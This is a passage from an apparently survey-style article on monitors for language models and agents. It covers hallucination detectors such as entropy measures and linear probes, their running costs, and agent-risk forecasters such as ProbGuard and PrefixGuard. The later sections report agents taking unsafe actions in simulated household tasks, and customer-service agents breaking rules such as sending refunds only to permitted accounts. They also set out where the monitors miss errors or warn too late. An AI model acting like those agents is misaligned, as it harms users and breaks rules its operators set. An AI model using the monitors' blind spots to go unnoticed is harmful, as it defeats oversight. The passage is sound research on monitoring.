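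Methods based on token probabilities offered the best balance of AUROC and speed. Average entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.76 on TruthfulQA, and maximum entropy reached 0.79 on HumanEval, but no method exceeded 0.63 on MBPP, the other programming set. In translation, the four token-probability methods averaged 0.73, compared with 0.64 for the two that use internal states and 0.59 for the black-box methods. The black-box average includes the random method, and SelfCheckGPT alone averaged about 0.66.

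Xie and colleagues tested the closed models on only 100 examples per dataset and could not use the methods that need internal states. The ranking of methods changed with the model. Maximum entropy did best for GPT-3 on question answering and toxic text, while maximum likelihood had the best or nearly the best AUROC for GPT-4 on everything except question answering.

Combining methods produced small and doubtful gains. On TruthfulQA with the model Vicuna, choosing at random among the verdicts of five methods gave an AUROC of 0.81, while the best single method scored 0.79. But a random choice should have true-alarm and false-alarm rates equal to the average of the five, so it shouldn't beat the best of them, and the result is probably luck or a mistake. The same table lists an AUROC of 0.72 for the purely random method, although the main results list 0.52. On MBPP, the best combination reached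 0.65, which is 0.02 above SelfCheckGPT alone.

The benchmark compares methods that could run during generation, but none of its five metrics records how far into the output an alarm came, so it doesn't show how much warning the methods give. The two methods that use internal states learn only what normal states look like. Later researchers trained detectors on labelled errors and tested them on long answers.

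### Flagging invented entities as the model writes

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) look for invented entities, such as names, dates and citations. An entity occupies particular tokens in the original text, so a detector can learn to flag it as it appears. A claim can be checked only once it is complete, and checkers usually reword it first.

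To create the labels, the researchers had models write long, detailed answers on subjects such as biology, famous people and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and marked each entity in the answers as supported, unsupported or lacking sufficient information. The researchers counted the last two as hallucinated. The labels contain many errors. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84 per cent. When the researchers planted 904 errors in passages from Wikipedia, the labelling system found 81 per cent of them but also flagged 16 per cent of the unchanged entities.

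The detector is a linear probe on a layer about 95 per cent of the way through the model. For every token it gives a probability that the token belongs to a hallucinated entity, and an entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong, so a probe trained to give every token a high score would learn partly from harmless words. Obeso and colleagues therefore gradually shift training from every token to the highest-scoring token in each entity.

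A second version adds LoRA adapters, small sets of trainable weights inside the language model's layers. The adapters improve detection but can change what the model writes. When training included a penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities, Llama-3.1-8B kept almost the same output distribution and the detector still had an AUROC of 0.89.

The table shows the AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B. LongFact and HealthBench require long answers, TriviaQA short ones, and MATH contains mathematics problems. The probes had no training examples from HealthBench or MATH.

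| Dataset | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

These results support Xie and colleagues' preference for token probabilities only for short answers. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, token entropy scored 0.94 on TriviaQA, slightly better than the linear probe's 0.92, but only 0.74 on LongFact, where the probe scored 0.85. Obeso and colleagues compared the probes with each output signal separately, so combining the signals, as Li and colleagues did, might narrow the gap. The probes also need to be trained on long answers to do well on them. Those trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than those trained on long ones.

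The version with LoRA caught 72 per cent of the hallucinated entities on LongFact, at a threshold that also flagged 10 per cent of the supported ones. If false alarms are independent, a long answer with 30 supported entities has a 96 per cent chance of at least one at that rate. The method can also miss false relationships between real entities, such as a correct title attributed to the wrong author.

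Obeso and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B answer questions from SimpleQA, using a program that stopped the model and abstained as soon as any token's score passed a threshold. Without monitoring, the model attempted about 80 per cent of the questions and got fewer than 30 per cent of those right. Lower thresholds raised the accuracy of the remaining answers, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers. The main obstacle is now the method's reliability rather than its speed, and the researchers conclude that it isn't reliable enough for production use.

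### What each kind of check costs

The running costs below come from different models, texts and computers, so only large differences between them mean much.

| Method | Extra work | Reported cost | Earliest alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Arithmetic on probabilities the model already computes | Under 0.1 milliseconds per output (Xie and colleagues) | At each token |
| Probe on the writer's hidden states | A small calculation in the same pass | Negligible (Obeso and colleagues); up to 12% more running time for AbnorDetector's lite version | At each token |
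| Probe on an observer's hidden states | One pass through a second model | 60–198 milliseconds per response (Rathmayr and colleagues) | After the observer has read the text |
| Repeated sampling | Several further answers, then a comparison | Five to ten times the computation for semantic entropy; about 1–3 seconds for SelfCheckGPT (Xie and colleagues) | After the further answers |
| Retrieval | Splitting the text into claims, searching and judging | Several searches and model calls per claim, with possibly tens of claims in a sentence (Obeso and colleagues) | After a complete claim and its searches |

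An operator can use a quick check to decide where to apply a slower one. Suppose an answer contains 100 entities, 20 of them invented. At the threshold described above, the probe with LoRA would flag about 14 of the invented entities and 8 of the real ones. Searching for evidence on those 22 would take less than a quarter of the searches needed for all 100, and would rule out most of the false alarms if the search worked well. The six invented entities that the probe missed would still go undetected. Obeso and colleagues did not test this combination of probe and search.

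### Forecasting an agent's unsafe states

An agent is a program that uses a language model to choose a sequence of actions, such as opening a web page or switching on an appliance. Its trace consists of those actions and their results. Some actions can't be undone the way a false sentence can be withdrawn, so to be useful, a warning needs to come before the action it concerns.

*ProbGuard* uses a Markov chain to estimate the risk that an agent will take an unsafe action. It calculates where the agent may go next, whereas LUNA and PoLLMgraph use their chains to score the path a model has already taken. ProbGuard's states are readable because an expert defines them with a few yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether it has been away for more than ten minutes. Each combination of answers is a state, and the expert marks some combinations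 as unsafe.

The system counts transitions between these states in recorded runs. It then adds one to the count of every physically possible transition, so that a rare accident doesn't get a probability of zero because it hasn't happened in those runs. Suppose a state can lead to one safe state or one unsafe state, and all eight recorded moves went to the safe one. The estimated probability of the unsafe move is then $(0+1)/(8+2)=0.1$.

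As a small example, suppose the stove is on. From the kitchen, the agent's next change of state is to finish and switch the stove off with probability 0.75, or to leave the room with probability 0.25. Once outside, it returns in time with probability 0.8 and stays away too long with probability 0.2. Let $u_K$ and $u_A$ be the probabilities of eventually reaching the unsafe state from the kitchen and from outside it. Then

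$$u_K=0.25\,u_A,\qquad u_A=0.8\,u_K+0.2.$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $u_A=0.25$ and $u_K=0.0625$. The probability of staying safe is therefore about 0.94 in the kitchen and 0.75 outside. With a threshold of 0.9, the alarm comes as soon as the agent leaves, while it still has time to go back.

The forecast depends on which conditions the expert included. In this example, an agent that left one minute ago and one that left nine minutes ago are in the same state, so they get the same probability, although the second is in much more danger.

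*ProbGuard* reports tests of a GPT-4o-mini agent on simulated household tasks. The researchers built a chain for each task from 30 runs and tried two responses. One stopped the agent, and the other added a description of the risk to its prompt and let it choose again.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
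| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Prompt again | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented nearly all unsafe behaviour but also most of the useful work. With the same forecasts, prompting the agent again left about as many tasks completed as stopping it at a threshold of 0.3, with half as many unsafe runs. Once the probabilities are stored in a table, looking one up takes less than 50 milliseconds, a small delay for an agent that has to wait for a language model.

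The warning times come from a different experiment, on the self-driving system Apollo, which does not use a language model. The paper's summary reports warnings up to 38.66 seconds before a collision or traffic violation, but that figure is for a threshold of 0.7, at which the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe test. At 0.5, the false-alarm rate was 75 per cent. Only the 0.3 threshold produced no false alarms, in safe runs from just six scenarios.

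At that threshold, the average warning time in the seven dangerous scenarios ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds, and in three it was under one second. The monitor's calculation takes about 0.1 seconds, so the shortest warning would arrive after the violation. The longer ones would give the car time to brake.

The paper also derives how many runs are needed for a formal guarantee on the estimated probabilities. An error of at most 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence required at least 185 runs in driving and 530 in the household tasks, but the researchers used only 30. The guarantee also assumes that the chosen states capture everything relevant to what happens next.

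### Scoring each step of an agent's run

ProbGuard needs an expert to define the unsafe states. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead learns warning signs from recorded runs labelled only as successes or failures. After each step, it converts the action and its result into word frequencies, then represents the step as a mixture of 16 or 32 learned event types. A small recurrent network processes these events in order and updates the estimated risk.

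The operator chooses a horizon $H$, and the score estimates the probability that the run will end in failure within $H$ more steps. In training, only the last four points of a failed run, including the end itself, count as positive when $H=3$, while every step counts as positive when the horizon is unlimited. Huang and colleagues set the alarm threshold on separate successful runs, aiming to raise an alarm in at most 10 per cent of them. They then measure the actual false-alarm rate on new successful runs, since it may differ from the target.

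Recall is the share of failed runs with an alarm before the last step. Lead measures how early the alarms come. If failed run $i$ has $T_i$ steps and its first alarm comes at step $A_i$, then over $N$ failed runs

$$\text{lead}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(T_i-A_i,\,0)}{T_i}.$$

An alarm at step 13 of 20 contributes 0.35, and a missed failure contributes zero. The table shows results for the shortest and the unlimited horizon on four collections: WebArena (web browsing), τ²-Bench (customer service), SkillsBench (varied tasks) and TerminalBench (command-line work).

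| Collection | Horizon | Recall | Realised false alarms | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 3 steps | 51% | 7.4% | 0.04 |
| WebArena | Unlimited | 66% | 9.1% | 0.40 |
| τ²-Bench | 3 steps | 99.7% | 12.3% | 0.17 |
| τ²-Bench | Unlimited | 88% | 10.8% | 0.55 |
| SkillsBench | 3 steps | 74% | 9.0% | 0.06 |
| SkillsBench | Unlimited | 70% | 10.1% | 0.56 |
| TerminalBench | 3 steps | 96% | 9.5% | 0.22 |
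| TerminalBench | Unlimited | 88% | 10.9% | 0.62 |

High recall is of little use if the warnings come too late to act on. One of the older methods, which flags unusual combinations of actions, caught every failed run in three of the collections, but its lead was only 0.04 to 0.08 of the run. PrefixGuard's lead on TerminalBench was 0.62, or about 23 steps in a run of average length (37 steps). PrefixGuard also ranked risky moments much better than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large language model that judged a sample of 200 partial runs per collection without special training. Using such a judge in practice would require a model call at every step.

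The long leads at the unlimited horizon may partly reflect how hard the tasks are. Every task in the test data also appears in the training data, so the network could learn which tasks usually fail and raise an alarm near the start, before the agent has done anything wrong. That could help an operator decide whether to assign the task to a person, but it is more like using a probe to predict failure before a model writes its answer than like detecting a mistake. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured performance on unseen tasks or agents.

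Their own comparisons also give only mixed support to the idea that the order of events matters. A simpler network that pooled the steps without tracking their order did worse on WebArena and SkillsBench, but better on τ²-Bench and TerminalBench. The recurrent network did slightly better on all four when it was given word frequencies directly instead of event types.

Huang and colleagues also use the event types to build a finite automaton that retains about 91 per cent of the network's ranking performance. Its average number of states ranges from 5 to 32, depending on the collection. An operator can follow a run through these states and compare it with the recorded actions. In one example, an agent trying to restore picture messaging on a customer's phone repeated several repairs but never changed the network mode from 2G. The first alarm came at step 13 of 20. Huang and colleagues did not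 test whether intervening then would have made the run succeed.

Lead is the number of steps from the warning to the end of the run, which may come long after the harm. PrefixGuard scores a step only after the agent has taken it, so it can't block that action. It is also trained on final outcomes, so it isn't trained to flag a harmful action in a run that eventually succeeds. When Huang and colleagues checked 265 successful customer-service runs against five explicit rules, such as sending refunds only to permitted accounts, they found violations in 21.
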